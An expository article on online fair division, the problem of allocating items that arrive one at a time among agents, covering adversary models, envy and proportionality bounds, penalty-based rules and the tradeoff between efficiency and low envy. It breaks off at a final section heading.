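# Fair and efficient allocation of items that arrive one at a time when values may be adversarial

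## The problem: giving out items as they arrive

Online fair division is the problem of sharing items among a fixed group of agents when the items arrive one at a time and each must be given to someone immediately, without knowing what will come next. It combines fair division, the study in economics and computer science of how to split things among people who value them differently, with the older theory of online algorithms, which covers how well a procedure can do when it must act on each piece of data before seeing the rest. Most results in the area are theorems showing either that an algorithm has a guarantee that holds whatever arrives or that no algorithm has such a guarantee.

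Aleksandrov, Aziz and colleagues formulated the standard model in *Online Fair Division* (2015) while helping Food Bank Australia, which passes donated food to charities that feed people. They had already built an app to route the delivery trucks, and then turned to the question of which charity should get what. Donations arrive throughout the day, staff must start handing them out almost immediately, most items cannot be split, and no money changes hands. Toby Walsh, one of the four co-authors, had described the problem a year earlier in *Allocation in Practice* (2014), which included two complications that the standard model leaves out. The food bank repeats the allocation every day, and charities have unequal claims because they differ in how many people they can feed.

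Recent papers often use shared computing as their example instead. Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge (2026), in *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary*, describe a cluster of GPUs (the processors used for machine learning) that several teams share. Blocks of spare capacity appear unpredictably. Leaving a block idle and interrupting a training run are both wasteful, so the scheduler has to assign each block as soon as it appears and cannot reassign it later.

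Aleksandrov and colleagues studied two simple rules for the food bank. Under the Like rule, each charity declares whether it likes the item, and a lottery picks a winner among those that do. A charity can lose every draw, leaving its clients without food that night. The Balanced Like rule therefore draws only among the interested charities that have received the fewest items so far. If every value is 0 or 1, no charity ever values another's bundle (the set of items it holds) at more than one unit above its own. With general values, the difference can be much larger. Suppose charity 1 values item *a* at 0 and item *b* at 100, while charity 2 values them at 1 and 99. Only charity 2 likes *a*, so it gets *a*, and *b* then goes to charity 1. Charity 2 values its own bundle at 1 and charity 1's at 99. Raising charity 2's value for *b* makes this gap arbitrarily large.

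### The model

There are $n$ agents and $T$ items. When item $t$ arrives, the algorithm learns the value $v_{it} \ge 0$ that each agent $i$ has for it, and must irrevocably allocate the item before item $t+1$ arrives. Values are additive, meaning that an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items in it.

An indivisible item, such as a crate of food, goes whole to one agent. If items are divisible, as hours of machine time nearly are, agent $i$ can receive a fraction $x_{it}$ of item $t$, and its total value is $\sum_t v_{it}x_{it}$. The fractions of each item add up to at most 1.

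Papers differ on whether the algorithm knows the number of items, $T$. *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations* (Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2023) fixes $T$ in advance in its worst-case analysis and scales all values to between 0 and 1. *Online Fair Division* (Du and Sun, 2026) lets the sequence stop without warning, so a guarantee has to hold after every item. Aleksandrov and colleagues also asked whether a charity could gain by misreporting what it likes. Papers on adversarial values mostly assume that the revealed values are true.

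### Who chooses the values

A food bank has little basis for predicting donations, which are often unsold or leftover stock. Theorists handle this by imagining an adversary who knows the algorithm and picks the values to make it do badly. A guarantee that holds against the adversary holds for every sequence of values the adversary could have picked.

What an algorithm can guarantee depends heavily on how much the adversary sees. An adaptive adversary chooses each item's values after seeing who received the earlier items. An oblivious adversary, which some papers call non-adaptive, fixes the whole sequence before the algorithm makes any random choice. The terms come from the general theory of online algorithms, where *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) set out the distinction.

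Two agents and two items are enough to show the problem. The first item is worth 1 to both agents. An adaptive adversary then makes the second item worth 1 to the agent who received the first and 0 to the other. Wherever the second item goes, the agent who missed the first item values their own bundle at 0 and the other agent's at 1. With the same item values, giving the first item to the other agent would have allowed each to receive something worth 1. Tossing a fair coin for the first item does not help, because the adversary sees the result before choosing the second item's values. An oblivious adversary must fix those values beforehand, say 1 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2. Half the time, the coin gives the first item to agent 2, the second goes to agent 1, and neither prefers the other's bundle. The expected gap between the two bundle values therefore drops from 1 to 1/2.

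A deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices, does no better against the oblivious adversary than against the adaptive one. The oblivious adversary can run the algorithm in advance on a first item, see who gets it, choose the second item accordingly, and so on. This produces exactly the sequence that the adaptive adversary would have chosen. For instance, if ties always go to agent 1, the sequence in the last paragraph beats the algorithm every time.

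Ben-David and colleagues also proved a kind of converse, in a general game of requests and answers. They measured algorithms by the competitive ratio, the worst-case factor by which an online algorithm falls short of the best solution made with full knowledge. If a randomised algorithm achieves some ratio against an adaptive adversary whose own solution is the best one in hindsight, then a deterministic algorithm achieves the same ratio. To see why, call a position lost if the adversary can force a win from it. From a position that is not lost, every request has an answer that leads to another position that is not lost, and always picking such an answer is a deterministic algorithm. Neoh and Teh (2026) use the same principle in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* to extend an impossibility result from deterministic to randomised algorithms.

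Random values are easier to handle than adversarial ones. Benadè and colleagues consider two random models. In the harder one, each item's type is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so agents' values for the same item may be correlated, but values for different items are independent. In the easier one, every agent's value for every item is drawn independently from a single distribution. Neither distribution may depend on $T$.

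Which opponent is realistic depends on the application. Cohen and colleagues argue that the oblivious one suits the GPU cluster, because spare capacity appears when other workloads finish, regardless of the scheduler's random choices. The adaptive one better describes a recommendation system, where exposure today affects later traffic.

### Fairness and efficiency on one example

Take two agents and three indivisible items, with these values:

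| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Three of the possible allocations bring out the definitions:

| Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Their values | Maximum envy | Social welfare | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 10 and 2 | 6 | 12 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 5 and 6 | 0 | 11 | 5.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 5 and 4 | 2 | 9 | 4.47 |

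An agent's *envy* toward another is how much more it values the other's bundle than its own, or zero if it prefers its own. In the first row, agent 2 values its own bundle at 2 and agent 1's at 8, so its envy is 6. Maximum envy is the largest envy over all pairs of agents.

An agent's *proportional share* is one $n$th of its value for all the items, which here is 5 for each agent. In the first and third rows, agent 2 gets less than this. An envy-free allocation that hands out every item gives each agent at least a proportional share. The reverse is also true with two agents, but not always with three. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent gets exactly a third of its total value, 10 out of 30, but values another agent's bundle at 12.

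An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no other allocation makes one agent better off without making another worse off. The third row is not Pareto efficient because item 3 is worthless to agent 1, and moving it to agent 2 produces the second row. The first row is lopsided but efficient, because agent 2 can gain only if agent 1 loses.

*Social welfare* is the sum of the agents' values for their own bundles, and *Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of those values, which is $\sqrt{5 \times 6} \approx 5.48$ in the second row. Some authors define Nash welfare as the product, which doesn't change which allocation is best but does change what "within a factor of two of the best" means. Social welfare is highest in the first row and Nash welfare in the second, because one small factor greatly reduces a product. *Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* (Banerjee, Gkatzelis and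 colleagues, 2020) describes Nash welfare as a balance between fairness and efficiency.

Values are *normalised* when every agent's total is 1, which in the example means dividing everything by 10. Adding values across agents makes little sense without some such step. If agent 2 reported 40, 40 and 20 instead, maximising social welfare would give it all three items. Rescaling one agent's values doesn't change which allocation maximises Nash welfare, because it multiplies every allocation's product by the same number. Normalisation can also come from how people express their values. Gkatzelis, Psomas and Tan (2020), in *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations with Normalized Valuations*, point to systems in which users bid from equal budgets of tokens. When items arrive one at a time, an algorithm that knows each agent's total also knows how much value is still to come.

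When a rule makes random choices, a property holds *ex ante* if it holds for expected values before those choices, and *ex post* if it holds for the allocation that results. Under the Like rule, agent 2 in the example always gets item 3 because no one else likes it, and a coin flip decides each of the other two items. Agent 1 expects 5 from its own bundle and 5 from agent 2's, while agent 2 expects 6 from its own and 4 from agent 1's, so there is no envy ex ante. Ex post, there is no envy when the coins split items 1 and 2, which happens half the time. With probability 1/4 agent 1 wins both and agent 2's envy is 6, and with probability 1/4 agent 2 wins both and agent 1's envy is 10, so the expected maximum envy is 4. An ex ante guarantee does little for a charity that got nothing today, and most of the theory for indivisible items concentrates on ex post guarantees.

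If items are divisible, no lottery is needed. Cutting every item in half gives each agent exactly its proportional share and leaves no envy, whatever the values turn out to be. But it wastes half of item 3 on agent 1. The difficulty in the divisible problem is achieving fairness without giving up efficiency.

### What is possible with all the items on the table

If two agents both want a single indivisible item, the one who misses out will envy the other, so the fairness requirement is usually weakened slightly. An allocation is *envy-free up to one item* (EF1) if any envy disappears once one item is removed from the envied bundle. A parallel notion, PROP1, lets each agent count one item it did not receive towards its proportional share. In the example, the third row is EF1 because agent 2 holds 4 and values agent 1's bundle at only 2 without item 1. The first row is not EF1 because agent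 2 holds 2 and still values agent 1's bundle at 4 after either item 1 or item 2 is removed.

When every item is available from the start, EF1 is easy to achieve. The agents can take turns picking their favourite remaining item. If we count rounds from an agent's first pick, that agent chooses before each rival in every round, so any envy comes from the one item a rival may have picked earlier. Another method, which Lipton and colleagues published in 2004, does not need to see the items in advance. It gives each item to an agent nobody envies. If there is no such agent, some agents must form a circle in which each envies the next, and each takes the next one's bundle. The method repeats this until there is an agent nobody envies. Just before a bundle received its last item, nobody envied its holder, so removing that item removes the envy. When items arrive one at a time, the first method fails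 because agents cannot pick items that have not arrived, and the second fails because it reassigns items it has already given out.

Neither method guarantees Pareto efficiency. For additive values, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, a paper first presented in 2016, proved that any allocation with the highest possible Nash welfare is both EF1 and Pareto efficient. Efficiency is immediate, as helping one agent at nobody's expense would raise the product. For EF1, suppose agent $i$ still envies agent $j$ after the removal of any one item from $j$'s bundle $A_j$. Among the items in $A_j$ that $i$ values, pick the item $g$ that costs $j$ the least per unit of gain to $i$, that is, with the smallest ratio $v_j(g)/v_i(g)$. The smallest ratio cannot exceed the ratio for the whole bundle:

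$$\frac{v_j(g)}{v_i(g)} \le \frac{v_j(A_j)}{v_i(A_j)}.$$

Persistent envy means that $v_i(A_i) + v_i(g) < v_i(A_j)$. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

$$\frac{v_j(g)}{v_i(g)}\,\bigl[v_i(A_i)+v_i(g)\bigr] < v_j(A_j),$$

which rearranges into the statement that moving $g$ from $j$ to $i$ increases the product of their values. So the original allocation did not have the highest Nash welfare. In the first row of the example, moving item 1 to agent 2 changes the values from 10 and 2 to 5 and 6, and the product from 20 to 30. (If every allocation leaves somebody with nothing, the theorem applies to a version that first gives as many agents as possible a positive value and then maximises the product among them.)

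Finding this allocation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large inputs, although the allocation always exists. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) gives an algorithm that finds an EF1 and Pareto efficient allocation in polynomial time when the values are bounded. Any conflict between the two properties in the online problem therefore comes from having to allocate each item before seeing the later ones.

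The same does not hold for social welfare. In the example, maximising the sum of values violates EF1 even when all three items are known in advance. An online algorithm may therefore fall short of the maximum total value partly because of the fairness requirement and only partly because future items are unknown.

Even in the example, allocating items as they arrive can rule out the best allocation. If item 3 is worth 2 to agent 2, reaching the highest Nash welfare requires splitting items 1 and 2. If item 3 is worth 20 to agent 2, agent 1 should get both, for a product of $10 \times 20 = 200$ against $5 \times 24 = 120$. No algorithm can be certain of the maximum in both cases, because it must allocate the first two items before it sees the third. Splitting them is still EF1 and Pareto efficient either way. Over longer sequences, an adaptive adversary can do much more harm. Du and Sun cite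 a result by Neoh and colleagues that, without information about future items, no deterministic online algorithm can guarantee EF1 or even any fixed fraction of it.

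## How small envy can be kept when values respond to past allocations

EF1 cannot be guaranteed against an adaptive adversary, so the next goal is to limit the amount of envy. In *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* (2018), Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues scaled every value to between 0 and 1 and studied how large the maximum envy must be after $T$ items. Their envy bounds reappear in *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations*. On this scale, an EF1 allocation has maximum envy of at most 1, because no item is worth more than that. When items arrive online, the maximum envy has to grow with $T$. The aim is vanishing envy, which means that the maximum envy grows more slowly than $T$, so envy per item tends to zero.

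The calculations below track $f_{ij}$, agent $i$'s value for agent $j$'s bundle minus $i$'s value for its own bundle. Agent $i$ envies $j$ when $f_{ij}$ is positive. An item worth $v$ to agent $i$ raises $f_{ij}$ by $v$ if $j$ gets it, lowers it by $v$ if $i$ gets it, and does not change it if anyone else gets it.

### Simple rules that fail

Giving each item to whoever values it most is an obvious candidate. Benadè and colleagues show how badly it can go with two agents, one of whom always values items at 1 and the other at 1/2:

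| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ... | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... | 1 |
| Agent 2's value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ... | 0.5 |
| Recipient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... | 1 |
| Agent 2's envy | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | ... | $T/2$ |

The allocation is Pareto efficient, but after 10,000 items agent 2 has nothing and its envy is 5,000.

That rule ignores envy. Giving each item to the most envious agent takes envy into account, but an adaptive adversary defeats this rule by making each new item worth almost nothing to the agent about to get it. In the next table, each new item is worth 0.01 to that agent and 1 to the other. The last two rows show $f_{12}$ and $f_{21}$ after each item.

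| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's value | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Agent 2's value | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Recipient | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $f_{12}$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 2.48 |
| $f_{21}$ | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 2.48 | 2.47 |

Each agent's envy grows by about 1 every two items, reaching about 49 after 100 items. Both agents would then be far happier if they swapped bundles. The rule depends on which agent envies most, but not on how much the item would reduce that agent's envy.

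Other sensible rules fail in similar ways. Benade and colleagues report that envy also grows in proportion to $T$ if each item goes to the agent whose getting it leaves the maximum envy smallest. *Perpetual Fully Online Horizon-Free Approximate Fairness* (Kahana, Segal-Halevi and Hazon, 2026) gives more examples. Taking turns fails if every odd-numbered item is valuable and every even-numbered one is nearly worthless. Giving each item to the agent whose bundle has the lowest value fails if agent 1 gets a first item worth 1 to both agents, and each later item is worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.01 to agent 2. Agent 2 then gets the next 100 items before its bundle reaches a value of 1, and agent 1's envy climbs to 99.

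### Allocating at random

Giving each item to one of the $n$ agents uniformly at random, regardless of their values, does much better. Each agent expects one $n$th of every item, so nobody envies anybody ex ante. Benade and colleagues find the adversary's best plan and use it to show that the resulting allocation stays close to envy-free, even when the adversary sees every draw before choosing the next item's values.

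That plan needs only the values 0 and 1. Suppose the plan is fixed except for one agent's value for one item. Under any given outcome of the draws, each $f_{ij}$ is a straight-line function of that value. The maximum envy is the largest of these functions and zero, so it is convex in that value, and so is its average over the draws. Because a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, the average is largest when the value is 0 or 1.

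The adversary's plan also never needs to set a value to 0. Take the latest point at which it sets some agent $i$'s value to 0, and change that value to 1. If another agent wins the item, $i$'s envy of the winner rises by 1, which can only help the adversary. If $i$ wins it, $i$'s envy falls by 1, which can lower the maximum envy only if $i$ was the most envious agent, say towards $j$. This loss is offset by an equally likely outcome in which $j$ wins the item and all the other draws are the same, because there the change raises $i$'s envy of $j$ by 1. Repeating the step removes every zero, so the adversary can do no better than to make every item worth 1 to everyone, and it gains nothing from watching the draws.

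Against this plan, $f_{ij}$ is a random walk. Each item moves it up by 1 with probability $1/n$, down by 1 with probability $1/n$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. One step has variance $2/n$, so after $T$ independent steps the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2T/n}$. With 10,000 items and 10 agents, that is about 45, while each agent holds about 1,000 items.

The maximum envy is larger than a typical pair's, because it is the worst of $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded steps can stray from its mean, gives

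$$\Pr[f_{ij} \ge \lambda] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{3n\lambda^2}{12T+2n\lambda}\right).$$

In the example, $\lambda = 220$ makes the right-hand side about 0.0000085. Summing over the 90 pairs shows that the chance of any envy reaching 220 is below 0.0008. Envy cannot exceed 10,000, so the expected maximum is below $220 + 0.0008 \times 10{,}000 = 228$. The true figure is about 97 when every item is worth 1 to everyone. The maximum envy is then the gap between the largest and smallest bundles, and ten roughly normal bundle sizes with a standard deviation near 32 typically span about three standard deviations.

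For general $T$ and $n$, choosing $\lambda = 10\sqrt{T \log T/n}$ reduces the total chance of failure to $1/T$, so the expected maximum envy is of order $\sqrt{T\log T/n}$. The proof assumes $T \ge n\log T$. For shorter sequences, dealing the items out evenly is enough, because each agent then gets at most about $\log T$ of them. Random allocation often gives items to agents who value them little, and the next section shows that this waste is unavoidable.

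### Replacing the lottery with a penalty

A charity may not want to hear that its supplies depend entirely on luck. A deterministic rule that does equally well must exist, because against an adaptive adversary randomising does not improve the best guarantee, but searching through all possible sequences to find it would take far too long. Benade and colleagues constructed a fast one. It attaches to each pair of agents a penalty that grows exponentially with envy, and gives every item to the agent who makes the total penalty smallest. After $t$ items the total is

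$$\phi(t) = \sum_{i\ne j} C^{\,T-t}\, e^{s(f_{ij}-\lambda)}, \qquad C = 1+\frac{e^{s}+e^{-s}-2}{n}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the maximum envy allowed, $s$ sets how steeply the penalty rises, and the power of $C$ accounts for the items still to come.

To prove that envy stays below $\lambda$, suppose the next item went to a random agent. For a pair $i,j$ in which $i$ values the item at $v$, the expected value of $e^{sf_{ij}}$ would grow by a factor of $1+(e^{sv}+e^{-sv}-2)/n$. This is at most $C$, and one factor of $C$ drops out of the formula when the item arrives, so the average of $\phi(t+1)$ over the $n$ possible recipients is at most $\phi(t)$. Giving the item to the recipient who minimizes $\phi(t+1)$ does at least as well as this average, so $\phi$ never rises. If $\phi$ starts below 1, it therefore ends below 1. After the last item, a pair with envy of $\lambda$ or more would by itself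 contribute at least 1 to $\phi$, so no such pair exists.

With $\lambda = 10\sqrt{T\log n/n}$ and a matching choice of $s$, the starting total is below 1 whenever $T \ge n\log n$. This reduces the lottery's factor of $\log T$ to $\log n$, and the limit always holds, not just on average. In the running example $\lambda$ is 480, but the constant 10 is mainly for convenience. Setting $s = 0.067$ and $\lambda = 135$ gives a starting total of about 0.95, so with those settings the rule never ends with envy above 135, whatever the 10,000 items are worth.

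With two agents, the rule approximately gives each item to the agent with the larger $v_i e^{s f_{ij}}$, which is the agent's value for the item multiplied by a weight that grows with its envy. Consider the sequence where agent 1 values every item at 1 and agent 2 values every item at 1/2, with $T = 10{,}000$ and the paper's setting for $s$ (about 0.017). Agent 1 gets the first 28 items, by which point agent 2's weight is twice agent 1's. The items then alternate, and agent 2's envy stays at about 14, compared with 5,000 under the rule that gives each item to whoever values it most.

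Envy can be kept even smaller by waiting and allocating items in batches of size $m$, as a food bank does when it allocates a day's donations together in the evening. Benade and colleagues first find a division of each batch that creates no envy and splits at most two items per agent. They then use the penalty method to choose a good rounding to whole items, which changes envy within the batch by at most 4. The envy behaves like a random walk with $T/m$ steps instead of $T$, so the guarantee becomes of order $\sqrt{T\log n/m}$.

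### Why no algorithm does much better

The lottery and the penalty rule both let envy grow roughly as the square root of $T$. To show that this is close to the best possible, Benade and colleagues designed an adversary that needs only two agents, L and R, and a record of which of them has received more items:

| State | Meaning | Value to L | Value to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_d$ | L has received $d$ more items than R | 1 | $v_d$ |
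| 0 | Both have received equally many | 1 | 1 |
| $R_d$ | R has received $d$ more items than L | $v_d$ | 1 |

Giving an item to L moves the state one place left, and giving it to R moves the state one place right. The values $v_d = (d+1)^r - d^r$, for some $r$ below 1, start at $v_0 = 1$ and fall as one agent gets further ahead, but by less at each step. With $r = 0.9$ they begin 1, 0.866, 0.822, 0.794.

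Suppose L is ahead. R valued the items in L's lead highly, and the items with which R could catch up are worth less to R. If the algorithm goes from $L_{d-1}$ to $L_d$ and back, L gets an item that R values at $v_{d-1}$ and R gets one that it values at only $v_d$, so R's envy rises by $v_{d-1} - v_d$. This difference is larger near the centre, so an algorithm that keeps the numbers of items nearly equal adds a little envy on every round trip, over thousands of trips. Round trips far from the centre add almost no envy, but to get there the algorithm must give L many items in a row. The first $K$ of these add $v_0 + \dots + v_{K-1} = K^r$ to R's envy.

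By symmetry, suppose that the algorithm spends at least half of 10,000 items on the left side of the chain. Trips to the right do not help R, because every item there is worth 1 to R and the agents receive equally many on the way out and back. If the algorithm goes no further left than $L_K$, its best plan is to go straight there, shuttle between $L_{K-1}$ and $L_K$, where round trips cost least, and return at the end. R's envy peaks just before the return. For $r = 0.9$ the costs are:

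| Furthest state | Envy from going out | Rise per round trip | Round trips | Peak envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 1 | 0.134 | 2,499 | 336 |
| $L_5$ | 4.3 | 0.0154 | 2,495 | 43 |
| $L_{17}$ | 12.8 | 0.0040 | 2,483 | 22.7 |
| $L_{100}$ | 63.1 | 0.0006 | 2,400 | 64 |

Envy peaks at about 22.7 or more at every distance. When it peaks, the adversary can make all remaining items worthless to both agents, so the envy remains at the end.

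For large $T$, the best distance grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so the peak envy is of order $T^{r/2}$. Since $r$ can be arbitrarily close to 1, the exponent can be arbitrarily close to 1/2. With more agents, the adversary makes every item worthless to all but L and R. If an algorithm tries to avoid this envy by giving most items to the other agents, one of them receives at least on the order of $T/n$ items, and either L or R values about half or more of those items at 1 each. The resulting bound is of order $(T/n)^{r/2}$.

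The two-agent problem resembles online vector balancing, which Joel Spencer introduced in 1977. Vectors arrive one at a time, and an algorithm adds each to a running total or subtracts it, trying to keep the total small. At each step, the adversary can present a vector of length 1 at right angles to the current total. Adding and subtracting it both increase the squared length by 1, so after $T$ steps the total has length $\sqrt{T}$. In the envy problem, an item's values cannot be negative, which often rules out such a vector, so the chain of states takes more work. Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2025), in *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy*, give order $\sqrt{T}$ as the best possible for both problems against an adaptive adversary, compared with roughly $\sqrt{\log T}$ against an oblivious one.

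### A rule that needs no information about the future

The penalty rule requires knowing the number of items, $T$, and the largest value any item can have, and a food bank knows neither. The rule also bounds envy only at the end of the sequence, and Kahana and colleagues show that envy can be high before then. Suppose $T$ is 100 million, and the early items are worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.1 to agent 2. The rule then gives the first 10,000 items to agent 1, which leaves agent 2 with envy of 1,000, ten times the square root of the number of items so far. Restarting the rule with a larger $T$ each time the sequence outgrows the old one does not directly give a guarantee between restarts.

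Rescaling values as larger ones appear does not work either. Suppose agent 1 has received 100 items, each worth 1 to it and 0 to agent 2, so that $f_{12} = -100$. An item worth 1,000 then arrives. Dividing all values by 1,000 changes $f_{12}$ to $-0.1$, so the penalty for that pair jumps before anyone has received the new item, but the proof works only if the total penalty never rises.

Kahana and colleagues avoid both problems by tracking deficits. For proportionality, an agent's deficit is the amount by which its bundle falls short of its proportional share of the items so far, divided by its value for the best item it missed. An agent at or above its share has deficit 0, so it holds no credit for past surpluses that a new, larger item could wipe out. Such an item can only make an existing shortfall smaller relative to the new scale.

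Each item goes to the agent that leaves the smallest value of

$$\Phi = \sum_i \left(z_i^2 + 4p^2\right)^p,$$

where $z_i$ is agent $i$'s deficit and $p = \ln n$ (or 1 if there are two agents). Raising to a high power makes the worst-off agents dominate the sum. The added $4p^2$ keeps the sum from changing too sharply when deficits are small.

The analysis needs to know only how a deficit would change under each of the $n$ possible choices of recipient. If the new item's value is a fraction $s$ of the agent's current scale, receiving it lowers the agent's deficit by $(1-\frac1n)s$, down to a minimum of 0, and each of the $n-1$ other choices raises it by at most $s/n$. These changes sum to at most zero, and their squares sum to less than 1. An expansion to second order then shows that, for the best recipient, $\Phi^{1/p}$ rises by no more than a fixed amount per item. So $\Phi^{1/p}$ grows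 at most linearly in the number of items, and since every $z_i^2$ is below it, the deficits grow at most as a square root. After every item $t$, each agent's bundle is worth at least its proportional share minus $c_t$ times its best missed item, where

$$c_t = e\sqrt{4p^2 + \frac{2\sqrt{e}\,p\,t}{n}},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{t\log n/n}$ once $t$ is well above $n\log n$.

For 10 agents and 10,000 items, $c_t$ is about 237, so if every item is worth 1 to everyone, each agent is sure to get at least 763 of a proportional share of 1,000. With the same values, the bound guarantees the agents nothing until about the 590th item, because $c_t$ exceeds the whole proportional share until then. A version for envy tracks every ordered pair of agents and measures agent $i$'s envy of $j$ in units of the item in $j$'s bundle that $i$ values most. In this example it limits envy to about 469, close to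 the 480 that the penalty rule guarantees when it knows $T$ and the largest value in advance. Its computing time per item grows with $n^2$ instead of $n$.

Cohen and colleagues point out that limiting envy to a multiple of the best item's value does not limit how many items must be removed to end it. Suppose agent $i$ has nothing, and agent $j$ holds one item worth 1 to $i$ and 900 items worth 0.01 each. The envy is 10, ten times the value of the best item, but removing the ten best items reduces it by only 1.09. Kahana and colleagues can limit the number of removals, again to roughly the square root of $t$, if the algorithm knows in advance which distinct values can occur. Whether an algorithm can do this without that knowledge is an open problem.

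They also prove a lower bound for the weaker aim of keeping every agent within a fixed amount $c$ of its proportional share, with values between 0 and 1. Take two agents and $c = 1$ as an example. Let $X_i$ be agent $i$'s remaining margin, which starts at 1 and becomes negative when the shortfall passes 1. The adversary makes the next item worth $2/(X_2+2)$ to agent 1 and $2/(X_1+2)$ to agent 2, and tracks the product $(X_1+2)(X_2+2)$, which starts at 9. The first item is worth 2/3 to both. Its recipient's margin rises by half of that and the other's falls by half, so the product becomes $3.33 \times 2.67 = 8.89$. The second item is worth 0.75 to the agent that got the first and 0.6 to the other. Whichever agent receives it, the product falls to 8.78.

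The product falls by the same amount whichever agent receives the item, so neither the choice of recipient nor randomness can slow it down. Once the product is below 4, one of its two factors must be below 2, and that agent's margin is negative. This takes at most 33 items. An exhaustive computation by Kahana and colleagues shows that an adversary can force a negative margin in 10 items, but no fewer.

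For $n$ agents, the same method forces a violation within $4e^2n^2c^2$ items, so $c$ must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{t}/(2en)$. This bound also applies to envy, because some agent always holds a bundle that agent $i$ values at least as much as the average bundle, so $i$'s maximum envy is at least its shortfall from that average. For a fixed number of agents, the bound removes the small gap in the exponent that the chain of states leaves. But it depends less favorably on $n$, and for 10 agents and 10,000 items it is less than 2. The exact dependence on $n$ is still unsettled for the proportionality version, where the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$.

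Growth with $t$ stops if old items gradually count for less. Kahana and colleagues multiply the weight of every past item by a constant below 1 each time a new one arrives. With a constant of 0.999 and 10 agents, their limit on the deficit stays at about 54 however long the sequence runs. For comparison, the discounted proportional share approaches 100 if every item is worth 1. Ignoring everything older than a few items works poorly, because it can miss a shortfall that keeps growing. Suppose items worth 1, 0.3 and 0.3 to both agents arrive in a repeating cycle, and agent 1 always gets the item worth 1 while agent 2 gets the other two. Over any three consecutive items, agent 2 receives 0.6 against a share of 0.8, a shortfall of only 0.2, but over the whole history its shortfall grows by 0.2 every cycle.

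The same method covers repeated public decisions, in which each round selects one option that may benefit several agents at once. Kahana and colleagues give the example of a supreme court choosing which petitions to hear, with regions or areas of law as the agents. An agent's proportional share is one $n$th of what it would have received if its favourite option had won every round. The analysis compares the $n$ agents' favourite options instead of the $n$ possible recipients of an item. Choosing agent $i$'s favourite lowers $i$'s deficit, and the other choices raise it by at most a small amount, so the same arithmetic applies. The rule keeps each agent's shortfall within the same $c_t$ after every round, now in units of the most the agent has had at stake in any single round so far.

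## Why low envy rules out efficiency in the worst case

Giving every item to a random agent keeps envy almost as low as any algorithm can, but it ignores how much each agent values the item. Benadè and colleagues proved that no algorithm with vanishing envy can guarantee better efficiency than random allocation in the worst case, even if the adversary has to fix all the values in advance.

### A scale for inefficiency

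Pareto efficiency is a yes-or-no property, so measuring partial efficiency requires a scale. Benadè and colleagues use one that Ruhe and Fruhwirth introduced in 1990. Let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s value for its own bundle. For $0 < \alpha \le 1$, an allocation is *α-Pareto efficient* if no other allocation gives every agent at least $u_i/\alpha$ and at least one agent more than that. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary Pareto efficiency, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the condition weaker.

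The three items from the first section are worth 5, 5 and 0 to agent 1 and 4, 4 and 2 to agent 2. If agent 1 gets item 3 and agent 2 gets the other two, their values are 0 and 8. Giving item 3 to agent 2 as well would raise agent 2's value to 10 and leave agent 1's at 0. Dividing 0 and 8 by 0.8 gives 0 and 10, which no allocation improves on, so the allocation is 0.8-Pareto efficient. It is not $\alpha$-Pareto efficient for any larger $\alpha$.

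For an algorithm that makes random choices, the definition can apply to agents' expected values (ex ante) or to the allocation that results (ex post). Under random allocation, agent $i$ expects $V_i/n$, where $V_i$ is its value for all the items. Dividing by $1/n$ gives $V_i$, the most any allocation can give agent $i$, so random allocation is $1/n$-Pareto efficient ex ante. It does no better than $1/n$ when each agent values only its own separate set of items. Random allocation has no ex post guarantee, because with two agents who each want a different one of two items, there is a 1/4 chance that both get the item they don't want.

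### The theorem and the sequence behind it

For every $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm with vanishing envy is $(1/n+\varepsilon)$-Pareto efficient ex ante against an oblivious adversary. This theorem also holds against an adaptive adversary, which can do anything an oblivious one can. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since random allocation has vanishing envy and giving each item to whoever values it most is fully efficient.

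The proof divides the $T$ items into $n$ equal segments. Each item in segment $i$ is worth 1 to agent $i$ and $\varepsilon$ to everyone else. For two agents, 1,000 items and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the values are:

| | Items 1–500 | Items 501–1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's value for each | 1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2's value for each | 0.1 | 1 |

If agent 1 takes the first 500 items and agent 2 the rest, each values its own bundle at 500 and the other's at 50. In hindsight, this allocation is both envy-free and Pareto efficient, but an algorithm with vanishing envy cannot make the choices that lead to it.

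### Envy has to stay small all the way through

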